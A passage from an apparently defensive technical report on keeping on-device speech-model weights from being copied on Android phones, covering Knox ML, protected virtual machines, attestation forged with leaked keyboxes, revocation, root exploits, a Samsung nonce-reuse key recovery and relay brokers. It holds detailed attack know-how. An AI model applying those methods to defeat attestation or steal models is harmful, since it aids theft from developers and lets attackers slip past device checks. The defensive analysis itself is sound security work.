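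The study probably missed some apps, since ten seconds of random taps cannot get past a login page. It would not have counted a banking app that attested only after the user logged in, and such an app might have used SafetyNet more carefully. The count of 62 apps is therefore a poor guide to how many used SafetyNet, and the study's figures for each mistake are only rough estimates.

Google has since made the most common mistake harder to make, because an app cannot read its own Play Integrity token. The developer still has to write the server's rules and can make other mistakes there, such as attesting only once, releasing the key after an error or forgetting to check a certificate hash.

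## Delivering the key to an isolated component instead of the app

When the dictation app receives the model key, it decrypts the weights into its own memory, where anyone who controls the operating system can read them. The developer could instead send the key to a component that the phone's hardware isolates from the operating system. This component decrypts and runs the model. The app sends it a recording and gets back text, but never holds the key or the weights.

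Attestation also becomes more useful. An ordinary check describes the phone at start-up and the app that made the request, so it can miss an owner who gains root later. An isolated component can have its own attestation, which includes a hash of the code that will hold the decrypted weights. If the isolation works, the weights stay secret even when the owner has root.

*MLCapsule* (2018) described an early version of this exchange. The secure hardware creates a key pair and attests to the program that uses it. The provider encrypts the model's secrets with the public key, and the hardware decrypts them inside the isolated program. On phones, this option exists mainly on Android, because Apple lets apps keep keys in the Secure Enclave but not run their own code there.

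### Samsung's Knox ML Model Protection

In 2021, Samsung introduced a service that delivered model keys to its own software on the phone instead of to the app. *Protect machine learning models using Knox Platform for Enterprise* (Snyder, 2022) uses the example of a physical therapy app that watches patients through the camera and gives feedback on their exercises. Developers could get a free licence.

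The service had four components, according to Samsung:

- **The encryption tool** ran on the developer's computer. It turned a TensorFlow model into an encrypted package with a policy for its use.
- **The platform service** ran on the phone, where it loaded and executed models for apps.
- **The trusted applet** held the keys. It ran in TrustZone, the Arm technology behind most phone TEEs.
- **The key server** sent keys only to phones that passed Knox Attestation, Samsung's own device check.

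Three keys linked the key server to the weights:

1. The Model Origin Key was an elliptic-curve key pair. Its public half came with the encryption tool, and its private half went to the trusted applet on each phone.
2. The tool generated a random Model Root Key for each package, encrypted it with the public origin key and put the result in the package.
3. The tool derived the Model Decryption Key from the root key, a random value and a fixed string. This key encrypted the weights with AES-256-GCM. Large models were in separate blocks, like the dictation app's 128.

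Attestation controlled access to the first of these keys, the private origin key. When an app first set up the service, the platform service requested this key from the key server, which required a valid Knox Attestation result before sending it over an encrypted connection. The server also encrypted the key for a second key pair derived from the phone's hardware root key, so a computer imitating a phone could not decrypt it.

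Developers could put one package on a public server for everyone, so every phone that used the package needed the same origin key. A thief who extracted that key from one phone could have decrypted every model encrypted for it, presumably including other developers' models. The dictation app's model key, by contrast, decrypts only one version of one model.

Each package also had a policy file that listed the allowed apps by package name, developer key and minimum version. To stop a thief from adding another app to the list, the tool derived a fourth key, the Model Validation Key, and used it to calculate an authentication code that covered the policy. The trusted applet rejected packages whose code did not match.

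The policy could not stop an allowed app from misusing the model. Samsung distinguished attackers who obtain the model from attackers who can only send it inputs and see its answers. It said the packages protected against copying by any third-party app, but protection against malicious queries depended on the allowed apps. An attacker who collects enough answers can train an imitation, although this takes more work than copying a file and the imitation is usually less accurate.

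### Where Samsung's service decrypted the weights

The trusted applet protected the keys in TrustZone but did not run the model there. Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model* explains that the applet derived the Model Decryption Key and returned it to the platform service. The service then decrypted the model and passed it to the phone's accelerators, such as the graphics processor.

The platform service was part of the Android system outside TrustZone, and it passed the decrypted model to other system services through shared memory. This kept the weights away from apps, including the one using the model. But someone who exploited Android after Samsung's start-up check of the firmware could probably have read the weights from the service's memory.

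Samsung's *Machine Learning and Neural Model encryption* says the readable model was never stored on the device. This can only refer to permanent storage. The service cleared its own memory when an app finished with the model, but copies could remain in the graphics processor's memory for some time.

Samsung discontinued Knox ML Model Protection with Android 15. It withdrew every version of the encryption tool, removed the programming interface from that release and advised developers to stop using it on older versions of Android. In its notice, Samsung gave no reason and named no replacement. Apps that relied on the service therefore needed another way to run their models on upgraded phones.

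### A prototype that keeps the weights inside

Putting the weights inside the isolated component closes the gap that Samsung's service left. *Offline Model Guard* (Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype that does this for speech recognition. The prototype uses an enclave, an isolated area of memory where a program can run and that the operating system cannot read or change.

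The team ran the model using SANCTUARY, a research system that shuts down one of the phone's processor cores, reserves some memory for that core alone and restarts the core with the enclave's code. When the enclave finishes, SANCTUARY clears its memory and returns the core to Android. The team avoided running the model in TrustZone's secure world because the programs there are poorly isolated from one another, and each additional program gives attackers more to exploit.

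The vendor releases the model in three phases:

1. **Preparation.** SANCTUARY hashes the enclave's code and gives the enclave a key pair. The enclave sends the vendor a signed report containing the hash and the public key. If the report is valid, the vendor encrypts the model with a key for this enclave and this model version, and the enclave saves the encrypted file in ordinary storage.
2. **Initialisation.** The vendor sends the model key to the enclave, which decrypts the model. If the user's licence has expired, the vendor withholds the key.
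3. **Operation.** The enclave receives speech from the microphone through TrustZone and returns text. It can process any number of recordings without contacting the vendor again.

The user also gets an attestation report, so they can check that the enclave runs the expected code before speaking to it. The enclave's code can be public because only the model is secret.

The prototype recognised spoken keywords in real time on a HiKey 960 development board. This shows that the exchange and the isolation can work on an Arm processor, but it is weak evidence that they would work for the dictation app. The dictation model takes up 2 GiB, whereas the prototype used a version of TensorFlow Lite for microcontrollers, which have very little memory.

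Bayerl and colleagues assume that the attacker controls Android but cannot attack the hardware. Their design encrypts the model separately for each enclave, but a developer could keep the attestation and encrypt the model once, with a shared key that is wrapped for each enclave.

*GuaranTEE* (2024) points out that SANCTUARY cannot run more enclaves at once than the phone has cores. It also says SANCTUARY lacks secure access to peripherals such as microphones, but Bayerl and colleagues say TrustZone can provide it.

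Large models also need an accelerator to run quickly. *Amulet* (2025) reports that constant transfers between a TEE and outside memory add more overhead as models grow, and prevent full use of the accelerators. Putting only some of a model's layers in the TEE reduces this overhead but leaves the other layers unprotected.

Newer designs bring the neural processor into the protected area. *TZ-LLM* splits its driver in two, so that a small trusted part handles the data and checks the work of the larger untrusted part. *FlexServe* (2026) uses the CPU's virtualization features to isolate both memory and the neural processor from a compromised Android kernel. Both are research systems that an ordinary developer cannot add to phones people already own.

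### How a protected virtual machine attests itself

Many recent Android phones can isolate software in a protected virtual machine, which needs no research hardware. A virtual machine is a software-defined computer with its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor keeps it separate from the rest of the phone. The hypervisor also stops Android from reading a protected virtual machine's memory, even if an attacker has taken over Android, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework (AVF) overview*.

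aospbooks' *Virtualization Framework*, an unofficial guide to Android's source code, explains the mechanism. The processor translates every memory address through tables that the hypervisor controls. When a protected machine starts, the hypervisor removes its memory from Android's tables, so Android has no address that leads there. The two sides can communicate only through memory that the machine deliberately shares.

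In its slides *Android Virtualization Framework* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2022), Google lists protecting machine-learning property among the framework's intended uses. It rejects TrustZone for this purpose as too privileged and too different from one phone to another.

A protected machine normally runs Microdroid, a small version of Android, with the developer's code on top. As it starts, each stage measures the next, from the chip's permanent code to the developer's program. The Android Open Source Project's *VM Remote Attestation* describes how the phone turns these measurements into an attestation:

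1. A small virtual machine made for this purpose sends its own measurements to Google's remote key provisioning server. The server checks that they come from a registered phone and from the right kind of machine.
2. This trusted machine compares the measurements of the developer's machine with its own. If they are consistent, it issues a certificate that leads back to Google.

The developer's machine also gets a private key that exists nowhere else. For the dictation app, the certificate might contain the following invented record:

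| Field | Value | What the server checks |
|---|---|---|
| attestationChallenge | 32 random bytes | The server sent them recently and nobody has used them |
| isVmSecure | True | Every stage started in normal mode |
| name | The dictation component | The server expects this component |
| securityVersion | 4 | The version is not below the developer's minimum |
| codeHash | A hash of the component's code | It matches a release that the developer has approved |
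| authorityHash | A hash that identifies the signer | It matches the developer's own signing key |

The last four fields appear once for each software package in the machine, so the server should check the whole list. It can then wrap the model key for this machine. For example, the component can create an encryption key pair and sign the public key with its attested private key.

This record identifies the program that will hold the weights more reliably than Android key attestation, which takes the app's name from the operating system. A protected machine's code hash comes from measurements made outside the main Android system. If someone adds a function that saves the weights to a file, the hash changes and the server can withhold the key.

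The table compares who can obtain the weights when different software receives the key.

| | Ordinary app | Knox ML | Protected virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the decrypted weights? | The app's memory | An Android system service and the accelerators | The machine's isolated memory |
| Can a modified app copy them? | Yes, if it gets the key | No | No |
| Can an owner who gains root after start-up copy them? | Yes | Probably | Only by also defeating the isolation |
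| Can an allowed app query the model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The record does not cover the main Android system, so the ordinary protocol's checks on the phone and the app are still useful. Someone with root could send the isolated model any number of recordings, so the component should limit how many requests it answers. It should also return only the text, because scores for each possible word would help a thief train an imitation of the model.

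### Storage and the strength of the isolation

To work offline, the component has to keep its key between uses. Each virtual machine has a 32-byte secret that Android cannot read, and the component can use it to encrypt stored data. On Android 14, any change to the component's code also changes this secret, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework API*. The component would therefore have to request the model key from the server again after every update.

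Google's *Android Security Paper* (2026) describes a newer feature, Secretkeeper, that lets authorised updates keep access to stored secrets. It also stops an attacker from rolling the machine back to an older version to exploit a flaw that the developer has since fixed. *Bringing Confidential Computing to Android* (Kuhne, Sridhara and colleagues, 2026) still describes this protection as experimental.

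The security of this arrangement depends on the hypervisor. In *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* (2025), Google announced that its hypervisor, pKVM, had achieved SESIP Level 5, a security certification for connected devices. As part of the evaluation, the security laboratory Dekra ran hands-on tests meant to represent attacks by skilled, well-funded adversaries with inside knowledge.

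Kuhne and colleagues are less satisfied, calling the hypervisor a single point of failure because one mistake in its memory tables could give Android access to a protected machine. They also consider attackers who read the phone's memory directly, for example by tapping the connection between the memory and the processor. Android makers have reasons to leave memory encryption off, including speed and battery life. Even when it is on, Android and the protected machines share an encryption key.

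The certification does not settle the second objection, because reading the memory chips bypasses the hypervisor. That objection matters more for controlling access to a model than for most uses of a phone, since the thief owns the device and can open it. But this attack requires equipment and skill that an ordinary root exploit does not.

Kuhne and colleagues propose moving protected machines to Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture, a newer processor design that adds a hardware check to each memory access and can encrypt each machine's memory with a different key. They had no such hardware, so they tested their system on a simulator and an older Arm board. Samsung has developed Islet, a platform for the same architecture, partly to protect AI models.

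### Which phones and apps can use it

The dictation app cannot use a protected virtual machine if its users install it from Google Play, because Android reserves the necessary permission for preinstalled software. On Android 14, only privileged system apps could have it, but since Android 15 any preinstalled app can. A developer can grant the permission on a test phone, so a prototype may work there even though the published app will not.

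Phone support is less of an obstacle. The framework first appeared on Google's Pixel phones with Android 13, and *Virtual Machine as a core Android Primitive* (Patil and Ang, 2023) announced its extension to selected Android 14 devices. By October 2025, most devices launching with Android 16 supported it, according to Android Authority's *Qualcomm's new Snapdragon chip misses out* (2025). Phone makers do not have to use pKVM. *Gunyah Hypervisor Software* (Heragu, 2024) describes how Qualcomm added support through its own hypervisor.

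A phone that can't run Android's Linux Terminal may still support protected virtual machines. The terminal needs ordinary virtual machines, whose memory Android can read, and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 supports only protected ones. As a result, the terminal fails on the Galaxy S26 Ultra but works on S26 models with Samsung's Exynos chip, as Android Authority's *Here's which Samsung Galaxy S26 phones support Android's Linux terminal* (2026) reports. A developer who used the terminal to test for protected virtual machines would wrongly exclude the Ultra.

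A phone may also support protected machines without supporting their attestation. The Android Open Source Project has "strongly recommended" remote attestation since Android 15, but manufacturers can turn it off, and it works only for machines that run Microdroid. An app with the right permission can check whether a phone supports protected machines, but the developer has to test attestation on each phone model.

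Google is using the technology for its own AI features. According to Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026), Android 17 introduces AISeal with pKVM, which isolates the processing of sensitive data from the rest of the phone. In May 2026, Google listed the virtualization framework and pKVM among the requirements for Gemini Intelligence, its AI features for high-end phones. It later removed both from the published list but kept the requirement for at least 12 GB of memory.

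Google has said that manufacturers will have to use isolation as strong as the certified pKVM's for various security functions, but it gave no date. That requirement would put the technology on more phones without letting apps from Google Play use it. For now, a phone maker can run a preinstalled dictation model in a protected virtual machine, while an independent developer has to send the key to the app. That developer can still keep the code that runs the model separate from the rest of the app, which would make it easier to move into a protected virtual machine if Google opens the feature.

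## Rejecting attestations forged with leaked keys

Android key attestation depends on the secrecy of the attestation key that signs each record. Anyone with a copy of that key can use an ordinary computer to forge a record of a locked, fully updated phone that does not exist. Apple avoids this problem by signing App Attest certificates on its own servers, so an iPhone holds no key that could sign them.

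### Why the signature still verifies

Let *r* be an attestation record, *s* the private attestation key and *p* the matching public key. The signature on the record is:

*σ* = Sign(*s*, *r*)

The server uses the public key *p* to check that the signature *σ* matches the record *r*. The check succeeds for any record signed with the private key *s*, whatever the record contains and wherever it was signed.

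On an intact phone, the record is accurate because KeyMint, which runs inside the secure hardware, signs only records it has created itself about keys it manages. Only KeyMint's code enforces this restriction, so another program with a copy of the attestation key can sign anything.

If someone forges a record for the dictation app, the server can't rely on any of the values in the record. The forger can get a fresh challenge by asking the server for one, as the app does. The hash of the manufacturer's boot key, the app's name and the app's signing certificate are not secret. The "attested" private key can be in ordinary memory, so once the server has wrapped the model key for it, the forger can unwrap the model key on a laptop.

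The forger cannot alter the certificates that came with the leaked key, because their signatures lead back to Google. Every forgery made with that key therefore contains the same certificate serial numbers and the same root, and most of the server's defences rely on these.

A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* argues that leaked keys have surprisingly little effect on the security of most services. A criminal who wanted to spread a fake banking app would need a steady supply of keys that Google had not yet revoked, and phishing is cheaper. The main exception is a service that uses attestation to decide which devices to let in, since its attackers control their own phones. A model gate is this kind of service, and a model thief needs only one key that works once.

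### How attestation keys leak

Many manufacturers installed factory keys by putting a keybox file on each phone for the secure hardware to import. If the manufacturer encrypts the file for one phone's hardware, a copy is useless on any other phone. But Android's reference code and suppliers' test tools often have a test mode that accepts unencrypted keyboxes, which helps engineers get new hardware working. If a manufacturer or supplier uses an unencrypted keybox on phones that go on sale, anyone who extracts the file has the key.

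Google forbids unencrypted keyboxes on production phones, but A-SIT Plus says fully automated tests for them are impractical, so Google has to rely partly on audits and manufacturers' assurances.

Keys have also leaked through firmware packages, the files manufacturers distribute to update their phones. Guardsquare's *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026) describes manufacturers publishing the decryption keys for a package that contained a keybox, along with the tools for installing it. Guardsquare, which sells app protection, says manufacturers have leaked keys knowingly and unknowingly.

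A flaw in the TEE can expose a key even if the manufacturer handled the key properly. *Bypassing Android Hardware Attestation from the Analyst's Chair* (Le Guevel, 2026) cites researchers who extracted keys from Qualcomm's TEE through a side channel, and others who broke the key protection in Samsung's. Attestation depends on the TEE being intact but cannot prove that it is.

According to A-SIT Plus, many phones with factory keys store them in a form that is useless outside the phone, so it is too pessimistic to conclude, as some people in the rooting community do, that every such phone is unsafe. But the server cannot tell from a certificate how the manufacturer stored the key, so it has to treat all factory keys as higher risk.

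### What revocation costs

Revoking a leaked factory key stops the forgeries, but it also makes attestation fail on every honest owner's phone that shares the key. If 100,000 phones share the key and 2% of their owners use the dictation app, revocation locks out 2,000 customers to stop perhaps a handful of forgers. Customers who already have the model can keep using it until their renewal date, when their phones will fail the new check.

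Those customers also lose access to other services. XDA Developers' *Google's Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* gives digital car keys as an example of one that depends on attestation. The phone's owner has done nothing wrong and cannot replace the attestation key, so the dictation app should explain the refusal and offer an alternative, such as processing speech on the developer's server.

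Google also had to rebuild its revocation system. Certificates used to contain the address of a revocation list, which Barnes and Willden (2019) described as not flexible enough in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*. Google replaced this system with the single list that servers download today, which also covers the older certificates. The list marks keys as either permanently "revoked" or temporarily "suspended", so a customer with a suspended key may be able to pass later.

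Counting the entries in this list would not show how many keyboxes have leaked. Some entries are for software flaws, one keybox can hold more than one certificate, and the list's format allows Google to remove entries for expired certificates.

Android Developers says Google finds leaked keys by analysing attestations in use, searching social media and other public sites, and receiving reports from researchers. Google is therefore likely to catch a publicly posted key soon. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that traded keyboxes often last between a few days and a couple of weeks. Many sellers offer keys that Google has already revoked or will soon revoke.

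Keys that attract less attention may last longer. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (August 2026) claimed that unrevoked leaked keyboxes were passing both Play Integrity and key attestation, and that Licel spotted misused keys two months early on average. Licel sells this information, so it has a reason to stress the delay. Its claim is still compatible with the shorter estimate, which covers keys already visible at scale.

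Revocation works much better against people who share keys than against a model thief who uses a key they haven't shared, and uses it only once. If the developer checks key attestations without Play Integrity, the thief sends the forged chain only to the developer's server, and Google may never see it.

### From SafetyNet to remotely issued keys

Google and the rooting communities have been responding to each other for more than a decade. Many people in these communities only want to use a banking app on a phone they have modified, but a model thief can use the same tools.

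SafetyNet, which Google introduced in 2015, first relied on software checks. A program on the phone looked for signs of tampering and sent its findings to Google. Whoever controls an operating system also controls what programs running on it can detect, so people wrote tools that hid the traces of root from SafetyNet while preserving root access. Google could add new checks, but the tools' developers could study those checks on their own phones, so both sides had to keep updating their software.

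Hardware attestation gave Google evidence from below the operating system, and in March 2022 Bires listed SafetyNet among the services that relied on it. Google still had to serve older phones that lacked working hardware attestation, so it accepted software evidence from them. It trusted each phone to report its own capabilities correctly, and some tools exploited this by making a newer phone appear to have only an older phone's capabilities. To close this gap, Google would have to require hardware evidence, which would also reject honest owners whose phones could not supply it.

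Google announced in 2022 that Play Integrity would replace SafetyNet, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026), and shut SafetyNet down in January 2025. Play Integrity had the same difficulty with older phones.

When a server required hardware evidence, the owner of a modified phone could no longer pass just by hiding root access and needed a signature that chained to Google's root certificate. Leaked keyboxes made such signatures possible. New tools intercepted an app's attestation request before it reached the TEE and returned a forged certificate chain. Guardsquare points out that people can build the same function into a modified version of Android, which leaves fewer traces for an app to find than a separate rooting tool does.

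This time, the design wrongly assumed that manufacturers could keep shared keys secret for as long as their phones were in use. Google responded by revoking leaked keys, which also harmed some honest owners. Revocation led to a cycle in which people shared a keybox, Google revoked it, and they moved on to another.

In May 2025, Google made hardware evidence the normal requirement for Play Integrity's device label on Android 13 and later. This made software tricks less useful but probably increased demand for keyboxes, because people who had needed only to hide root now needed a valid hardware signature. Some honest users lost their labels, and the change did not address signatures made with leaked keys.

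Keybox holders also found a way to make their keys last longer. In January 2026, Guardsquare described a relay in which the keybox stays on one remote phone, and other phones send it their attestation requests and receive forged responses. Many people can use the key without having a copy, so it is less likely to appear on a public site where Google or a security company would find it. Google can still revoke the key if it notices the forged chains, but the operator can then switch to another keybox without changing anything on the other phones.

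Remote key provisioning, the only scheme on phones that launch with Android 16, removes the shared secret that made these forgeries possible. Phones that use it finished moving to Google's new root in April 2026. The drawback is that they depend on Google for regular new certificates. Older phones keep their factory keys and the old root, so developers must either accept the remaining risk or reject the owners of those phones.

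### What the server should check

Servers can easily recognise factory keys because of the change of root. Any attestation created under the old root since 10 April 2026 must have come from a factory key. The table shows how a server could use this for a valuable model.

| Certificate chain | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Leads to neither Google root | A software attestation or a device outside Google's programme | Refuse |
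| Contains a revoked or suspended certificate | A forgery, or an honest owner who shares a leaked or faulty key | Refuse, and offer another service |
| Old root, but the phone model launched with Android 16 | A forgery or a false model name | Refuse |
| Old root and an older phone model | An honest owner, or a forgery with a key that Google has not revoked | Require more evidence |
| New root | A phone with remote provisioning | Continue with the ordinary checks |

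The server must refuse software attestations, even though some unmodified phones cannot produce any other kind. The key that signs these attestations is public, so anyone can forge one. Accepting them as a fallback would repeat SafetyNet's mistake, because a modified phone could pass by appearing to have no secure hardware.

A server can also accept forged attestations without any leaked key if its verification code is faulty. Black Hat's *Breaking Chains* (2025) summarises a talk about vulnerabilities researchers found in a system that used key attestation to block bots. Before launch, the developer should test the server with certificate chains it should reject, including one from a public software key and one with an extra certificate at the end.

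A key server is always online, so it can refresh its copy of the revocation list as often as Google's instructions allow. Some Android code has been more lenient because it has to work on phones without a connection. *Store certificate revocation status locally* (Chan) describes a policy that accepts certificates if a check in the past 30 days found them valid. Under such a policy, a traded keybox that Google revoked after two weeks could keep passing for another month, which would be far too long for controlling access to a model.

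The server should also save the serial numbers from every chain it accepts. Each time the revocation list changes, it can search these records for accounts that used the newly revoked keys. The developer can then stop renewals for those accounts and look for others that behaved the same way. Most users of a revoked factory key are honest, so a match does not prove theft.

Developers can add leaked keys to a private blocklist before Google revokes them. A-SIT Plus recommends extra lists for services that have their own evidence of abuse or stricter requirements.

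A-SIT Plus considers it reasonable for a high-security service to prefer remotely provisioned keys to factory keys, or even to require them. Before requiring them, the developer can record for a month what share of users have chains that lead to the old root. Refusing those users may be acceptable if they make up 3% of the total, but at 40% the developer will probably need another approach.

The server could delay releasing the model. When a phone with a factory key first asks for the dictation model, the server could process the user's speech itself for two weeks, then check the revocation list again and ask for a new attestation. This would give Google time to revoke many traded keys. Meanwhile, the user would have to wait for offline dictation, and their speech would leave the phone. The delay would not stop someone with a key that nobody else had used.

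Another option is to also require Play Integrity's strong label, because Google may detect a misused key before adding it to the revocation list. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, since Licel claims that some leaked keyboxes pass both checks.

The server can check whether the phone model is consistent with the key's history. Guardsquare gives the example of a factory key from one manufacturer's phone being used in requests from another manufacturer's phone. It also recommends checking for remotely provisioned keys that appear on clearly different phones, because Google certifies each of these keys for only one phone.

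The server gets the phone model from the app or the attestation record, and a forger can falsify both. A careful forger will name a model that matches the keybox, so comparing the two mainly catches people who use a leaked key on whatever phone they own, which is a common way to use one.

A sudden increase in requests made with one factory key is another sign that the key may have leaked. If 2,000 of the dictation app's customers share a factory key and each renews once a month, the server should see about 67 requests a day with that key. A jump to 700 could mean that many people are using a leaked copy, although it could also follow a new release of the model. This check will not catch someone who steals a model with a single request.

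Repeating the attestation check can keep later versions of a model from a forger whose key has been revoked, but it can't protect a version the forger already has. If the dictation app's server checks again after 30 days, Google may have revoked a traded key by then, and the forger will need another to get the next version.

GrapheneOS recommends pinning, in which a server stores a phone's key and requires later attestations to come from the same phone. Someone with a leaked keybox then cannot impersonate an existing customer's phone. But pinning does little to protect a model at the first request, because the server has no stored key to compare against and a forger can enrol a nonexistent phone as a new customer.

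### What remains possible after the 2026 change

Unrevoked factory keys are still the simplest way to forge an attestation. Licel reported them in use in August 2026, four months after phones with remote provisioning had moved to the new root. Guardsquare expects abuse to be difficult to prevent until servers stop trusting phones with factory keys. A developer can already stop trusting those phones in one app by accepting only the new root, but will lose customers with older phones.

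Factories can leak attestation keys only under the older scheme, because under the newer one they have no private key to lose. A serious flaw in a phone's TEE could still expose keys that the phone created itself, although Android Developers says that key leaks affect only the older scheme. A stolen attestation key would stop working when its certificate expired, and Bires wrote in 2022 that these certificates would generally be valid for up to two months. If the thief also extracted the phone's permanent key, they could presumably request new certificates until Google blocked that phone.

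A flaw in the start-up process can produce a false attestation without exposing any key. In cases Guardsquare describes, an exploit makes the bootloader report that it is locked while the phone starts a modified system. The TEE then signs a false record with a genuine key. The exploit works on several phone models with remote provisioning, and one such phone can answer attestation requests on behalf of other phones. The server cannot detect this from the signature or the boot fields. It can refuse the affected phone models if its operator knows about the flaw, and Google can stop renewing those phones' certificates.

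*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed on recent Pixel phones that an owner who gains root through an exploit after start-up does not need to forge an attestation.

A newer concern is that forgers might not need to steal a key. Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, reports that a source told the security expert Bruce Schneier that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, had been broken. This claim is second-hand and lacks details, but Google is already moving websites away from the curve. It announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys.

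If someone could calculate a P-256 private key from its public key, any attestation certificate with such a key would be as useful to a forger as a leaked keybox. Revocation could not keep up, because every phone sends its certificates, which contain the public keys, to the servers that check it. Google's new attestation root uses the larger P-384 curve, but that would not protect a chain with a P-256 key lower down. The Chrome deadline does not apply to Android attestation, but a developer can record which curves appear in users' certificate chains to see how many people a similar deadline would affect.

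## Limiting the damage when a compromised device passes

A phone can supply a genuine attestation and still let its owner copy the model. The owner may gain root after a clean start, the secure hardware may have a flaw that exposes its keys, or the phone may obtain an approval for another device. In these cases the signed statements are true, but the server wrongly treats them as proof that the model is safe from copying. No attestation key has leaked, so Google has nothing to revoke.

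| Situation | What the attestation correctly shows | What the server wrongly concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Root after start-up | The phone started an approved system | That system is still in control |
| Flaw in the secure hardware | The secure hardware created the key | Nobody can copy the key |
| Relay | A genuine phone answered the challenge | The same phone will use the model |

### Root after a clean start

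In August 2026, Buchanan used camera apps to demonstrate the problem. Under the C2PA standard, a camera signs its photos so that viewers can check their origin. On Android, C2PA camera apps use key attestation, Play Integrity or both to show that nobody has altered the app to sign other files. Google's Pixel Camera app has the highest security rating the C2PA programme currently defines. Buchanan still used the app's key to sign an AI-generated image, and a C2PA checking site accepted it as an unedited photo from the app. He also signed a video, which YouTube labelled as captured with a camera until Google apparently removed the label by hand.

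The bootloader stayed locked and the phone still had its manufacturer's verified-boot keys, so Google's servers would issue C2PA keys to it. Buchanan never extracted those keys from StrongBox. But StrongBox has to rely on the operating system to identify the app making a request, and root gave him control of the operating system, so he could pose as the camera app and have StrongBox sign any data he liked.

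Buchanan first gained root with low-cost equipment that causes errors in a phone's hardware. By the time he published, there were easier, free rooting tools based on GhostLock, a flaw in the Linux kernel at the core of Android. *This new app lets you root your Galaxy flagship without tripping Knox* (Siddiqui, 2026) described one that worked on the Galaxy S25 Ultra. It left the bootloader locked, the owner's data in place and Samsung's permanent tamper record unchanged, and the phone still passed Play Integrity. Four weeks later, Buchanan wrote that a similar tool, which he had tested on a Pixel 8a and a Pixel 9a, worked on fully updated Pixels.

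Other researchers found different routes to root within weeks. *OEMpocalypse Now* (Maar, 2026) described exploits that let an ordinary app gain root on Samsung flagships from the Galaxy S23 to the S26, many Xiaomi phones, and recent flagships from Oppo, OnePlus and Realme. The exploits use flaws in code that the manufacturers added to Android, and they work on the S26 series, which the GhostLock tool could not root. One of Maar's recordings shows a Galaxy S26 Ultra with a locked bootloader. In late September, *OnePlus Flaws Let Malicious Apps Gain Root Access* (Jungco, 2026) reported two more unpatched flaws in OnePlus's version of Android.

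Buchanan says that root exploits now appear faster than Google can release fixes, partly because of large language models. He adds that governments and phone forensics companies keep private stocks of exploits. A well-funded model thief could do the same, and servers cannot look up unpublished flaws.

### What root gives a model thief

A model thief gains more from root access than a photo forger does, because the thief needs the rooted phone only once, while the forger needs it for every picture because the signing key cannot leave it. The thief can have the secure hardware unwrap the model key, or let the dictation app decrypt the model and then copy the 2 GiB of weights from memory. Uploading the weights over a 100-megabit connection takes about three minutes. After that, neither the private key in StrongBox nor the renewal date restricts use of the copy.

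Root access from the GhostLock tool disappears at every restart, but a thief needs it only long enough to copy the model.

The thief can also gain root either before or after the attestation, because the attestation describes only the clean start and the private key keeps working. The server could prompt the user to restart the phone before attesting, but the thief could regain root before opening the app.

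If malware gains root on an honest customer's phone, secure hardware still prevents it from extracting the private key and using it elsewhere. But this doesn't solve the developer's problem, which is a customer who wants to copy the weights.

### When the secure hardware has a flaw

The private key is safe on a rooted phone only if the secure hardware works as designed. In *Trust Dies in Darkness*, Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool (2022) showed that it did not on about 100 million Samsung phones. They studied Keymaster, the program that managed keys in the TEE, in 26 firmware versions for Galaxy flagships from the S8 to the S21.

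Keymaster encrypted each key with AES-GCM and gave the result to Android to store. AES-GCM is safe only if the same nonce is never used twice with the same encryption key. On the Galaxy S9, Keymaster could use one encryption key for all of an app's keys, and it let Android choose the nonce, so anyone who controlled Android could make a nonce repeat.

AES-GCM encrypts data by combining it with a stream of bits that depends only on the encryption key and the nonce. Let *S* be that stream, *K₁* and *K₂* two stored keys, and ⊕ the operation that combines two strings bit by bit. If the nonce repeats, the two ciphertexts are:

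*C₁* = *K₁* ⊕ *S*

*C₂* = *K₂* ⊕ *S*

Combining them cancels the stream:

*C₁* ⊕ *C₂* = *K₁* ⊕ *K₂*

Someone who already knows *K₂* can then calculate *K₁*, even though *K₁* was never readable outside the TEE.

From the Galaxy S10 onwards, Samsung added a random value to each encryption key, which would have prevented this attack. But the older format was still in the code, and an attacker who controlled Android could make Keymaster use it for new keys. The S20 and S21 were vulnerable too, even though they had StrongBox. The S8 was not vulnerable because its Keymaster ignored any nonce that Android supplied.

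Attestation did not reveal the problem because the TEE had created the weakly protected key itself and so issued a valid certificate. Shakevsky and colleagues could then recover the private key. Someone with that key could use it on another computer and ignore the limits that Keymaster would have enforced, such as an expiry date or a PIN requirement.

The flaw also broke secure key import, in which a server sends a key that only the secure hardware should be able to read. On the S9, an attacker could recover the imported key from its encrypted copy in storage. The import function on newer phones did not accept the old format, so the team recovered the private key that unwraps imported keys and used it to decrypt the server's message. They demonstrated this on the S10 and S21. An attacker could therefore have read a model key imported this way, even though every check on the server had passed.

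Samsung fixed both problems before the study appeared. In August 2021 it removed the option to choose a nonce, and in October it removed the old format from phones that launched with Android 9 or later. The dictation app's server accepts only phones with fixes from the past six months, so it would reject any phone that still had these flaws.

For an ordinary app, a flaw like this gives an attacker with root little extra, because they can already read the weights from the app's memory. It does more harm when the developer has relied on the secure hardware to hide the model key from Android. The flaw also lets the attacker answer later requests without the phone if the server releases new model keys for a public key it checked earlier. If the server requires a new attested key at each renewal, the attacker needs the phone again.

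### Devices that answer for others

Apple warned developers at its 2026 conference that a compromised device can still pass App Attest and act as a broker, creating valid attestations for modified copies of an app on other devices.

A fresh challenge does not prevent this. It shows that the attestation is new, which stops someone from replaying an old one. But the modified copy can request a challenge and pass it to the broker, whose phone can answer while the challenge is still valid. The server receives a recent answer from a genuine phone and cannot detect that it came through another device.

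A shorter time limit would not help much either. An uncompromised phone can take more than nine seconds to create a key in StrongBox, while forwarding a message to another continent usually takes less than half a second. A limit short enough to catch forwarding would also reject honest users with slow phones.

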